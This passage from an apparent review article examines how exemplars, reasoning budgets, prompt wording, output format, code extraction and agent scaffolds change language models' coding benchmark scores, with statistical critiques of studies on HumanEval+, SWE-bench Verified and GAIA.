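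The evidence therefore doesn't support one rule for all reasoning models. Exemplars seem most useful when they supply facts about the task, such as a project's conventions, or keep a small model from repeating the same reasoning. They are riskier when they mainly demonstrate how to reason.

### Why trained reasoning could make exemplars unnecessary or harmful

An exemplar can show a model the output format and how to break a problem down. A model that has learned to follow instructions needs less help with the format, and a reasoning model has also had extensive practice at breaking problems down. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) supports this account for strong models more generally. In most of its tests, prompts without exemplars did as well as or better than prompts with them, and it concluded that the exemplars mainly aligned the output format.

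Exemplars could do harm if the model imitates reasoning that is worse than its own. DeepSeek similarly argues that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so training on them can keep a model from finding better strategies. A three-step plan in a prompt may have the same effect, leading a model to write three steps and stop when it would otherwise have tried two approaches and tested both.

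Even irrelevant context can shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave two open reasoning models 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, either alone or with additional material in the prompt:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy | Reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b, accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem alone | 87% | 22,837 | 89% | 10,666 |
| Long input | 85% | 17,429 | 88% | 7,173 |
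| Conversation with several turns | 81% | 6,222 | 83% | 6,156 |

In the conversation, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 73% fewer reasoning tokens and lost 6 points. With this many problems, that loss is too large to be due to chance, though the losses of 1 and 2 points with a long input may be due to chance. The extra material did not consist of exemplars, so the experiment only suggests how exemplars might do harm. It also can't separate the effects of shorter reasoning and distraction.

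Shorter reasoning could also explain some of the benefits of exemplars. A small model that repeats the same doubts hundreds of times may answer better if an exemplar leads it to stop earlier, but the same exemplar may lower the score of a stronger model that uses the extra tokens to find errors.

Step-by-step code exemplars would probably influence a reasoning model less than they influenced PaChiNCo. The base model had to make its choices while writing the program, so the program's style could affect them. A reasoning model can compare several approaches before it writes any code, so the exemplars may affect only the layout. None of the experiments above tested this by giving a reasoning model the same exemplars in both vanilla and step-by-step code.

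### Reasoning effort as a setting

With a reasoning model, the evaluator also has to decide how much reasoning to allow. Many developers offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, and an evaluator can also limit the number of tokens. These choices are part of elicitation because they can change the score without changing the model or the wording of the prompt.

Token limits are much higher now than in the older studies. Jiang and colleagues limited each response to 300 tokens, which was plenty for code-davinci-002. Qwen3.5-27B used about 23,000 reasoning tokens per LiveCodeBench problem, and *Reasoning Shift* allowed it up to 80,000. If the limit is too low, the software cuts off the response before the model writes the program, and the problem counts as unsolved even if the reasoning was correct up to that point.

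More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy much. In the study by Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning took 2,000 to 7,000 tokens per problem, while a plan took 200 to 700. The longer reasoning raised the average score across all six models by only about 1 point more than the plans did. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often reasoned for too long about simple tasks and sometimes rewrote parts of a HumanEval problem that it should have left unchanged.

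A larger budget is more likely to matter on problems with many steps. Rudyk and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which o1-mini outperformed GPT-4o by 16.67% on problems that needed more than five reasoning steps and by 2.89% on simpler ones. An evaluator who tests low effort on easy problems could therefore conclude that effort hardly matters, and then underestimate the model on hard ones.

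Reasoning effort also complicates comparisons by pass@k. Suppose one attempt uses 20,000 tokens at high effort and 2,000 at low effort, so ten short attempts use as many tokens as one long one. If each short attempt has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, ten of them have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct program. But if the model can solve the problem only with long reasoning, all ten fail. The better option depends on the problems and on whether the user has tests to pick out the correct program.

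The budget may determine whether exemplars seem to help. An exemplar that shortens the reasoning could raise the score under a tight budget, because more responses would contain a finished program, but lower it under a generous budget by making the model stop too soon.

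## 2023 to 2026: how far wording and output format alone move coding scores

A change in wording or punctuation may change a model's score even though, unlike an exemplar or a plan, it usually adds no information about the task. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only details such as spacing and separators in few-shot prompts and found large differences in the accuracy of several open models. According to *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025), Mizrahi and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrases of a prompt also led to very different scores on various tasks, including describing code. Mizrahi and colleagues called for scores that combine the results of many prompts.

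Later studies attribute part of these effects to how answers are scored. If a script accepts an answer only in one exact form, a prompt can lower the score by leading the model to phrase a correct answer differently. Coding benchmarks avoid this by running the program, but the scoring script still has to find the program in the model's response.

### Twenty-seven prompts for the same problems

Jadhav and colleagues tested wording and output format together on the 164 problems of HumanEval+. They varied three parts of the prompt and used three versions of each:

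- **Output format:** no requirement, code inside a JSON object, or code between XML tags.
- **Persona:** none, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
- **Urgency:** none, a request for thoroughness and accuracy, or a story about a production outage that could cost someone their job.

This gives 27 combinations, and none of them adds a fact about the problem. Five OpenAI models wrote one program per problem for each prompt. Four of them used greedy decoding, while the reasoning model o3-mini accepts only a temperature of 1. The bare prompt in the table has no format requirement, persona or urgency:

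| Model | Bare prompt | Worst of 27 | Best of 27 | Range in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 6.1 |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 31.7 |

Averaging the scores of the nine prompts that share a feature shows how much each part of the prompt mattered. GPT-4o-mini averaged 82.0% when it had to answer in XML, 78.1% with no format requirement and 75.4% in JSON. Its average rose from 76.6% without urgency to 80.2% with the outage story, while the persona changed it by at most 1.7 points. For GPT-4.1, no part of the prompt changed the average by more than about 1 point.

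### Gains that don't add up

The design also allowed Jadhav and colleagues to test whether the effects of separate additions predict the effect of combining them. They calculated an interaction term for each prompt with all three additions:

I = actual score − (bare score + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

Each effect is the change in score when that addition appears alone. If the effects simply add up, I is zero.

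The largest interaction occurred when GPT-4o-mini had to answer in JSON and the prompt combined a senior developer persona with moderate urgency. With the bare prompt, the model solved 121 problems. The published predictions imply that JSON alone added 9 problems, moderate urgency alone added 14, and the persona alone reduced the total by 4. If these effects simply added up, the model would have solved 121 + 9 + 14 − 4 = 140 problems, or 85.4%, with all three. It solved 120, or 73.2%, so the interaction I is −20 problems, or −12.2 points.

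GPT-4o-mini scored lower than predicted on all eight triple combinations, by 7.6 points on average. GPT-4o averaged 4.2 points below prediction, while both GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted. Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall "super-additive degradation" and say the 12.2 points amount to about 20 more failures per 164 problems.

Those 20 failures are counted against the predicted score, and the model solved only one problem fewer with the combined prompt than with the bare prompt. Of the 16 triple combinations for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, 13 scored higher than the bare prompt, one scored the same, and two scored one problem lower. GPT-4o-mini's best score came from one of the longest prompts, which combined XML, the senior persona and the outage story. Its worst score equals the one implied for the generic persona alone.

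The combined gain from two instructions can be smaller than the sum of their separate gains even if the instructions don't interfere with each other. If JSON and urgency each help the model solve the same nine problems, using both can't add those nine twice. For GPT-4o, adding the separate gains predicted a score of 94.5% for two of the combinations, which is higher than any score in the study.

The formula also gives the bare prompt a lot of weight. All three effects are measured from the bare score, so the prediction equals the sum of the three single-addition scores minus twice the bare score. If the bare prompt scored three problems too low by chance, all eight predictions would be six problems too high. The eight shortfalls for GPT-4o-mini are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

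Jadhav and colleagues suggest XML as a safer choice than JSON in prompts with several constraints. This fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose average interaction was −10.7 points with JSON and −4.6 with XML. GPT-4o showed the reverse, with about −1 for JSON and −7 for XML.

### McNemar's test on two of the prompts

In McNemar's test, b is the number of problems that only the first prompt solves and c the number that only the second solves. If the prompts are equally good, each of these problems is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a series of coin tosses. The test statistic is

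χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level. The ratio b/c, called the odds ratio, describes the size of the difference.

GPT-4o-mini solved 136 problems with only the outage story added, and 120 with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency. The published odds ratio of 3.67 implies that the model solved 22 problems only with the first prompt and 6 only with the second. McNemar's statistic for this split is (22 − 6)² / 28 = 9.1. If each of those 28 problems were equally likely to favor either prompt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

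The p-value of 0.004 is unconvincing because Jadhav and colleagues did not choose the two prompts in advance. They compared the best of the six prompts with one addition to the worst of the eight prompts with three. There are 48 such pairs, and the most extreme will often look significant by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 48, a deliberately strict correction, raises it to about 0.18.

A fairer test of adding the persona and urgency compares JSON alone with all three together. The model solved 18 problems with JSON alone that it missed with all three, and 8 with all three that it missed with JSON alone (p = 0.076), so the net loss of 10 problems could be due to chance.

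The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o. With its best prompt, it solved 25 problems that it missed with its worst prompt, and it missed only 4 that it solved with the worst. This is the most extreme of 351 possible pairs, but the p-value stays just below 0.05 even when multiplied by 351 to correct for that selection. GPT-4o therefore seems to perform better with some of these prompts than with others.

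### How much of the range is chance

The range of scores across 27 prompts exaggerates the effect of wording because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores, which are partly due to chance. The range tends to widen as an experimenter tries more prompts, even if all of them are equally good.

Even with greedy decoding, a small change in wording can change whether a model solves a borderline problem, without making the prompt better in general. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) also cites an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of the same prompt, at settings intended to be deterministic. Jadhav and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they can't separate this variation from the effect of the prompt.

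Suppose 25 of the 164 problems are borderline, and a model solves each of them half the time whatever the prompt. Its scores then have a standard deviation of 2.5 problems. The gap between the highest and lowest of 27 such scores averages about four standard deviations, which is 10 problems or 6.1 points. GPT-4.1's range is also 6.1 points, so it could have arisen without any systematic effect of wording.

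The gap between GPT-4o-mini's highest and lowest scores is 24 problems, or 14.6 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only if 144 of the 164 problems were borderline, which is impossible for a model that solves three quarters of them. Its average scores with XML and JSON also differ by 6.6 points. Format probably matters for this model, but by less than 14.6 points.

### Finding the program in the response

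Requiring JSON or XML changes the scorer's job as well as the model's. JSON writes a line break inside a string as `\n`:

```json
{"solution": "x = 1\ny = 2"}
```

When models return code inside JSON, they sometimes write `\\n` where a line break requires `\n`. The parser then produces a backslash and the letter n, and Python stops with a syntax error. Jadhav and colleagues report that this mistake leads to pass rates near zero unless the software corrects it. Without the correction, a reader would wrongly conclude that models can't program when they have to answer in JSON.

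Unformatted answers can fail in similar ways. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* reports that some responses began with a language name, such as "java", which kept the program from compiling. The experimenters had to remove these labels before scoring. Whether these failures should count depends on the purpose of the test. An application that needs valid JSON can't use an invalid response, but the response may still contain a correct solution.

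Extraction may also explain o3-mini's strange results. The model solved 59.8% of the problems with the bare prompt, but averaged 88.6% with JSON and 88.1% with XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's hidden reasoning separates problem-solving from formatting, so a required format serves as a helpful template for the answer.

This explanation doesn't fit the other prompts well. Every prompt with at least one addition scored between 77% and 92%, including those that added only a persona or urgency, neither of which gives the model a template. Jadhav and colleagues put the average gain from a format requirement at about 11 points, which implies that the eight other prompts without a format requirement averaged about 80%. Most of the jump from 59.8% to 88% therefore reflects something unusual about the bare prompt.

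The bare prompt apparently consisted of little more than the start of a function, with no request to complete it. For unformatted answers, the extraction software searched first for a marked code block and then for a function definition. If o3-mini returned only the missing lines of the function, or wrapped them in an explanation, the software may have failed to assemble a working program. For this to explain the low score, o3-mini would have had to answer in a different form from the other models, which received the same prompt and did much better.

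Jadhav and colleagues recorded which extraction method the software used for each response, but they don't report how often each method failed. Reading the failed responses would show which explanation is right. Until then, the 31.7-point range is weak evidence of how o3-mini's programming ability depends on wording.

### The layout of the problem

Thureck and colleagues changed the layout of the question and left the form of the answer alone. They rewrote the HumanEval problems as JSON, as Markdown (a simple way of marking headings and tables) and as YAML, another data format. The wording of each description stayed the same, including the spelling mistakes. In a further version, a small model from Mistral AI rewrote the descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4o answered each version of each problem ten times at its default settings:

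| Version of the problem | pass@1 | Problems never solved in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JSON | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 4.9% |
| Original (called "vanilla" in the study) | 88.6% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by another model | 74.8% | 18.3% |

The average scores of the four versions with the original wording are within 2.8 points of each other, and none of the new layouts differed significantly from the original. Thureck and colleagues used a test that doesn't pair scores by problem, so it could have missed small differences. But ten runs per problem remove much of the sampling noise, and the averages are close enough that a large effect of layout is unlikely.

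The rewritten descriptions lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 14 points. Thureck and colleagues suggest that the Mistral model adapted the prompts to its own training data and made them less suitable for GPT-4o. A simpler explanation is that it changed or dropped parts of the task. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 30 of the rewritten problems, compared with 6 of the originals, and those 24 additional failures could account for the whole drop. Poor phrasing would be more likely to lower the success rate on many problems than to reduce it to zero on a few. Thureck and colleagues checked only a sample of the rewritten prompts, so they can't rule out such errors.

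### System prompts with and without exemplars

The system-prompt study used CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python problems. Its five system prompts form a sequence from 21 to 117 tokens, and each one adds a rule to the one before. The previous section described how three fixed exemplars lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on Java. The full results for Java with greedy decoding show that the system prompt mattered mainly when there were exemplars:

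| System prompt | No exemplars | Three fixed exemplars | Three retrieved exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 39.6% | 14.3% | 26.1% |
| Plus: follow the given function signature | 42.2% | 20.4% | 37.0% |
| Plus: handle invalid inputs | 37.8% | 25.2% | 39.1% |
| Plus: think step by step in private | 40.4% | 26.1% | 40.9% |
| Plus: cover edge cases | 40.0% | 29.6% | 39.6% |

Every longer system prompt scored significantly higher than the minimal one when the prompt included exemplars of either kind, but none differed significantly from it without exemplars. With retrieved exemplars, the single rule about the signature (the function's name, inputs and output type) raised the score by 10.9 points. The published odds ratio implies that the model solved 31 problems it had failed without the rule and failed 6 it had solved. The same rule added 7.4 points at a temperature of 1, so the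 effect doesn't depend on greedy decoding.

The retrieved exemplars came from a separate collection of code and probably didn't follow CoderEval's conventions. A reminder to follow the signature may have stopped GPT-OSS-20B from copying the wrong kind of function. The reminder made little difference without exemplars, because there was nothing to copy.

On Python, GPT-OSS-20B scored between 17% and 24% with greedy decoding, and no system prompt had a significant effect in any of the three settings. The system prompt would have seemed important to an evaluator who tested only Java with exemplars, but not to one who tested only Python.

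### Rewording and added information

Zi and colleagues varied how much information each prompt gave, using HumanEval and two sets of 60 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. One set requires serial programs, and the other requires programs that use OpenMP to divide work between processor cores.

For each problem, GPT-4.1 first wrote a very detailed description with the reference solution in view. Zi and colleagues then produced shorter versions by summarising it in 10 to 200 words or by removing paragraphs or sentences. At the other extreme, one prompt contained only the function signature and any necessary setup code. These were the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open code model:

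| Description | HumanEval | ParEval, serial | ParEval, OpenMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original benchmark prompt | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Most detailed prompt | 86.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

Given only the signature, the model solved 28% of the HumanEval problems and 48% of the OpenMP problems. A 50-word summary raised the HumanEval score to 80%, and a 100-word summary scored as high as the most detailed prompt. On the OpenMP problems, a 200-word summary reached only 80%.

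The 30-point gain on OpenMP is far larger than the effect of any layout in Thureck and colleagues' experiment, but the detailed prompts included part of the solution. One original problem is to compute the running totals of a list of numbers. In the OpenMP version, even a 25-word summary of the detailed prompt explains how to split the list into chunks, add up each chunk separately and then correct the partial results, so the model no longer has to work out how to divide the calculation between cores.

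Zi and colleagues also edited or regenerated the detailed prompts for 19 of the 60 OpenMP problems, and for 6 serial ones, until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved them at least 80% of the time. The model's near-perfect scores were therefore partly built into the experiment. They show that it could turn a detailed enough design into working code, but not that it could produce the design.

A comparison of effects from these studies shows the difference between rewording and added information:

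| Change to the prompt | Model and benchmark | Change in pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem laid out as JSON | GPT-4o, HumanEval | +1.5 points |
| Problem laid out as YAML | GPT-4o, HumanEval | −1.3 |
| Senior developer persona | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | −1.7 (average) |
| Answer required in JSON | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | −2.7 (average) |
| Answer required in XML | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | +3.9 (average) |
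| Detailed description | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, HumanEval | −0.6 |
| Detailed description | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, ParEval serial | +18.3 |
| Detailed description | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, ParEval OpenMP | +30.0 |

Rewording typically moved these scores by a few points, except when a prompt interfered with code extraction or accidentally changed the task. Adding information had large effects where the original prompt left difficult decisions to the model. It brought no gain on HumanEval, apparently because the original descriptions already contain most of what a model needs.

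The boundary between style and content isn't always sharp. An instruction to follow the function signature adds no facts about the problem, but it specifies which part of a confusing prompt the model should trust. Adding "Handle invalid inputs" may change only the style of the prompt in one benchmark but reveal a hidden requirement in another, if the tests there check invalid inputs.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

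OpenAI's models seem to have become less sensitive to prompt style. Thureck and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by He and colleagues in which prompt format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4.1 models had about half the range of the GPT-4o models, which Jadhav and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's work on instruction following in GPT-4.1. Size alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was almost as stable as GPT-4.1.

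Part of the improvement may come from the benchmark, though. The GPT-4.1 models solved almost 90% of HumanEval+ with the bare prompt, leaving fewer problems where wording could make a difference. Their scores might vary more on harder problems.

Familiar problems can also make a model look stable. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) added typos, synonyms and paraphrases to prompts for four models and measured how much the structure of the generated code changed. The code changed least on old problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, which the models had probably seen in training. It changed more on recent LeetCode problems and most on open-ended tasks written for the study. The study didn't test whether the programs worked, and a program can change a lot and still be correct. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so results on it may well understate how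 sensitive a model is to the wording of an unfamiliar request.

Larger open models weren't consistently more stable when prompt style changed. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote HumanEval prompts in the style of programmers with different moods and personalities, such as a frustrated beginner or a calm senior architect. They tested 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was more stable than larger ones.

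Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability are largely independent, because the correlation between them was not significant (−0.43, p = 0.12). But with 14 models, only correlations of about 0.54 or more in either direction are significant, so more accurate models may still tend to be moderately less stable. A weak model can also seem stable because it fails with every wording.

Some reasoning models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt than non-reasoning models. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predicted the output of programs before and after adding misleading comments that didn't affect what the programs did. Among reasoning models, GPT-5's accuracy stayed the same and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 2.5%, but o4-mini's fell by 14% and Qwen3-235B's by 28%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, fell by 21%. Misleading comments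 are a harsher test than neutral rewording, so these results don't directly show how much a paraphrase would change accuracy.

None of these experiments included the strongest coding models of 2026. The best evidence that newer models are less sensitive to prompt style comes from tests of two generations of OpenAI models on short Python functions.

### Does the prompt change which model wins?

Changing the prompt can change a ranking of models only if some models gain more than others. In Jadhav and colleagues' results, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on all eight triple combinations, but its lead ranged from 1 problem to 19. Depending on the prompt, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that the cheaper model is just as good or that it is far behind.

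The rank of o3-mini depended even more on the prompt. With the bare prompt, it came last of the five models, 14 points behind GPT-4o-mini. With JSON, its average matched GPT-4.1-mini's and was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's. It also scored higher than GPT-4.1 (79.9% to 76.8%) on the different set of programming problems that Gao and colleagues used. If extraction caused o3-mini's low score with the bare prompt, its last place is a measurement error.

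Adding detail to prompts preserved the order of models better. Zi and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on detailed prompts that kept 80% of their paragraphs. On the serial ParEval problems, the 14B model's score rose from 80% with the original prompts to 93%, and the 1.5B model's rose from 52% to 64%, so the gap between them hardly changed.

Gao and colleagues found larger changes in rank on tasks other than writing code. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked anywhere from 3rd to 18th on code review and vulnerability detection, depending on the prompt. But all 26 models average between 26.9% and 31.7% on code review, so a change of 1 or 2 points can move a model past many others. On code translation and predicting a program's inputs or outputs, most models kept the same rank, and none moved by more than five places.

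### Evaluation over many prompts

Evaluators can make a result less dependent on a particular wording by treating prompts, like problems, as a sample. They write or collect several prompts for the same task, run every model on all of them, and report the average and the spread. Using the same prompts for every model keeps the comparison paired.

Gao and colleagues applied this method to code, averaging scores across three prompts per task. For code generation, they took three templates from existing benchmarks. For tasks such as summarising code, they used one template and two paraphrases of it written by GPT-4o, which they checked by hand.

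They also tried to reduce extraction errors. If a response contained exactly one marked code block, the software ran that block. Otherwise, a second language model had to identify the intended program. Using a second model handles unexpected layouts better than fixed rules, but that model might correct a mistake while copying the code and so inflate the score.

How much averaging helps depends on how much scores vary between prompts. GPT-4o-mini's range of 14.6 points over 27 prompts corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3.7 points. The standard error from having only 164 problems is about 3.2 points, so choosing a single prompt adds about as much uncertainty as the benchmark's limited size. Averaging over three random prompts from the 27 would reduce the uncertainty from prompt choice to about 2.1 points. Three paraphrases of one template would probably help less, because they resemble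 each other.

Averaging over prompts can also change the size of one model's lead over another. With the bare prompt, which was unusually bad for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 scored 16 points higher. Averaged over all 27 prompts, GPT-4.1 scored about 89% and GPT-4o-mini about 78.5%, a difference of about 10 points.

An average still depends on which prompts go into it. If two prompts score 88% and a third scores 60% because of an extraction error, the average is 79%, which describes none of the three. Reporting the individual scores makes such a case easy to spot.

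The average score across prompts estimates how a model performs with a typical prompt from the set. The best score is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do with a good prompt, but luck inflates it most. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the best prompt on one half of the problems and reporting its score on the other half.

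## 2024 to 2026: agents, and scores that depend on the software around the model

In most of the experiments described so far, a model wrote its program in one or two responses, without running it. Since 2024, developers have increasingly tested their models as agents, which can open files, run commands and correct their mistakes before submitting an answer.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a model connected to a computer by software called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a command that searches the project for a function name. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In this way the model reads files, edits them, runs tests and revises its edits until it submits an answer or reaches a limit.

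*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately simple scaffold. It provides a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stops the model after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. If the conversation gets too long for the model, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages except the instructions.

The scaffold also contains most of the prompt elements that earlier studies varied. Its standing instructions include thinking step by step before each command. For repair tasks, it adds a plan to find the faulty file, fix the bug, write a test that demonstrates the bug, run the tests, and submit. Models without built-in tool support also get an example of how to format a command, in which the task is to count the days since a given date. The scaffold also involves choices that a single prompt does not, such as how much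 of the earlier interaction the model sees and what happens after a malformed command.

Scaffold choices can determine whether a weak model solves any problems. Dettmers (2026) found that small open models solved none at first because they got function names slightly wrong when calling tools. Changing the scaffold to match each name to the closest existing function raised the solve rate to 7%. Having the scaffold also add the closing tags that the models sometimes left out of tool calls raised it to 14%.

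### One repair under two scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems based on bug reports from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

One of the problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When a login attempt has no username, Django searches the database for a user anyway, and the report asks for this search to stop. The login function begins roughly like this:

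```python
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
    # next: search the database for this user
```

The `if` statement is there for sites that identify people by another field, such as an e-mail address. The official repair adds a check directly after it:

```python
    if username is None or password is None:
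        return
```

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2, asked to recall the repair from memory, had the right idea but put the check at the top of the function. With the check there, the function returns before it looks for the e-mail address, so Django rejects everyone who logs in by e-mail.

A bare scaffold might give the model only a command line and an instruction to fix the bug and submit. The model finds the function, inserts the check at the top, confirms that a login without a username no longer reaches the database, and submits. If a hidden test logs in with an e-mail address instead of a username, the problem counts as unsolved.

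A more elaborate scaffold might run the project's existing login tests after every edit and return any failures to the model. When the e-mail login test fails, the model moves the check below the `if` statement and submits a correct repair.

The model and its initial idea are the same in both cases. A more careful model might have run the existing tests without being made to, and then the elaborate scaffold would not have helped it on this problem.

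### Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% and 62.2%

The best-known example of a scaffold effect comes from Pimpale and colleagues. In their simple scaffold, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 62.2%. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the strongest scaffolds usually give a model more tools or more computation. Many also use separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying.

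With 500 problems, a gap of 29 points is far too large to be sampling noise. But the comparison was not controlled, because another team produced the higher score and Pimpale and colleagues picked it as the best on a public leaderboard. The model's version also matters, since the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in the simple scaffold, 6 points less than the October version.

A later analysis of the leaderboard, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), found almost the same range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems (34% to 63%) across nine scaffolds. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. The choice of scaffold doesn't explain all of this variation, because scores also differed in five cases where a team submitted the same scaffold and model more than once. Those scores differed by a median of 5.4 points,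 and in one case by 23.

Both scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now history. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the problems with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. Simple scaffolds did much better than that. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that leaves most decisions to the model, alongside scores that developers reported with their own scaffolds:

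| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

(The survey groups Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, but these two scores appear to belong to Opus 4.5.)

The two newer models gained less from their developers' scaffolds. They may have learned to take steps on their own that older scaffolds had to enforce, such as running the tests after an edit. But they were also closer to the benchmark's maximum score, which left less room for any scaffold to help.

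### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. One of its two reasons was that some of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair fails if it has no function of that name. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%.

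The other reason was that models had seen solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some official fixes from memory. This can help a model pass even an unfair test, because it may have memorized the name the test requires.

These faults don't explain the gap between 33% and 62.2%, because both scores come from the same problems. They matter more among high scores, where a difference of a few points may mean only that one model has memorized more of the solutions.

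OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Scaffolds also change while a benchmark is in use. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels that benchmark "Flawed" and notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A model tested after the upgrade could therefore score higher than an equally good one tested before it.

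### A preregistered comparison on GAIA

Leaderboard entries differ in computation, date and the skill of the team as well as in scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a planned comparison instead and registered the hypotheses before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistance, such as web research and reading files, so the results may not carry over to coding. Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each, with three scaffolds:

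- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, which has one role for breaking down the task, one for using the tools, and one for reviewing progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Most of the others failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software package couldn't read. The defect mainly affected Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, so the gap between a Claude model's best and worst scaffold depends heavily on how one counts those runs. At Level 2, the gaps were:

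| Model | Failed runs counted as wrong answers | Runs affected by the defect excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, excluding the affected runs. This 28-point gap is the largest in the study, but it may be too high. The defect occurred when a model fetched web pages, so the lost runs may have involved harder questions than average. About 18% of Opus's Planner-Actor-Rater runs didn't finish. The gap would be 14 points if all of them had failed and about 32 if all had succeeded.

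The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. For Opus, both planning scaffolds beat ReAct by similar amounts, which could be because of the planning or the web search.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loop. At Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater, though the confidence intervals overlap. At Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly its worst scaffold. Haiku's own plans may have lowered its score, as happened with the small model code-cushman-001 in the self-planning study.

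Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off because the costs were unpredictable. A model that can't reason at length before it acts may benefit more from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

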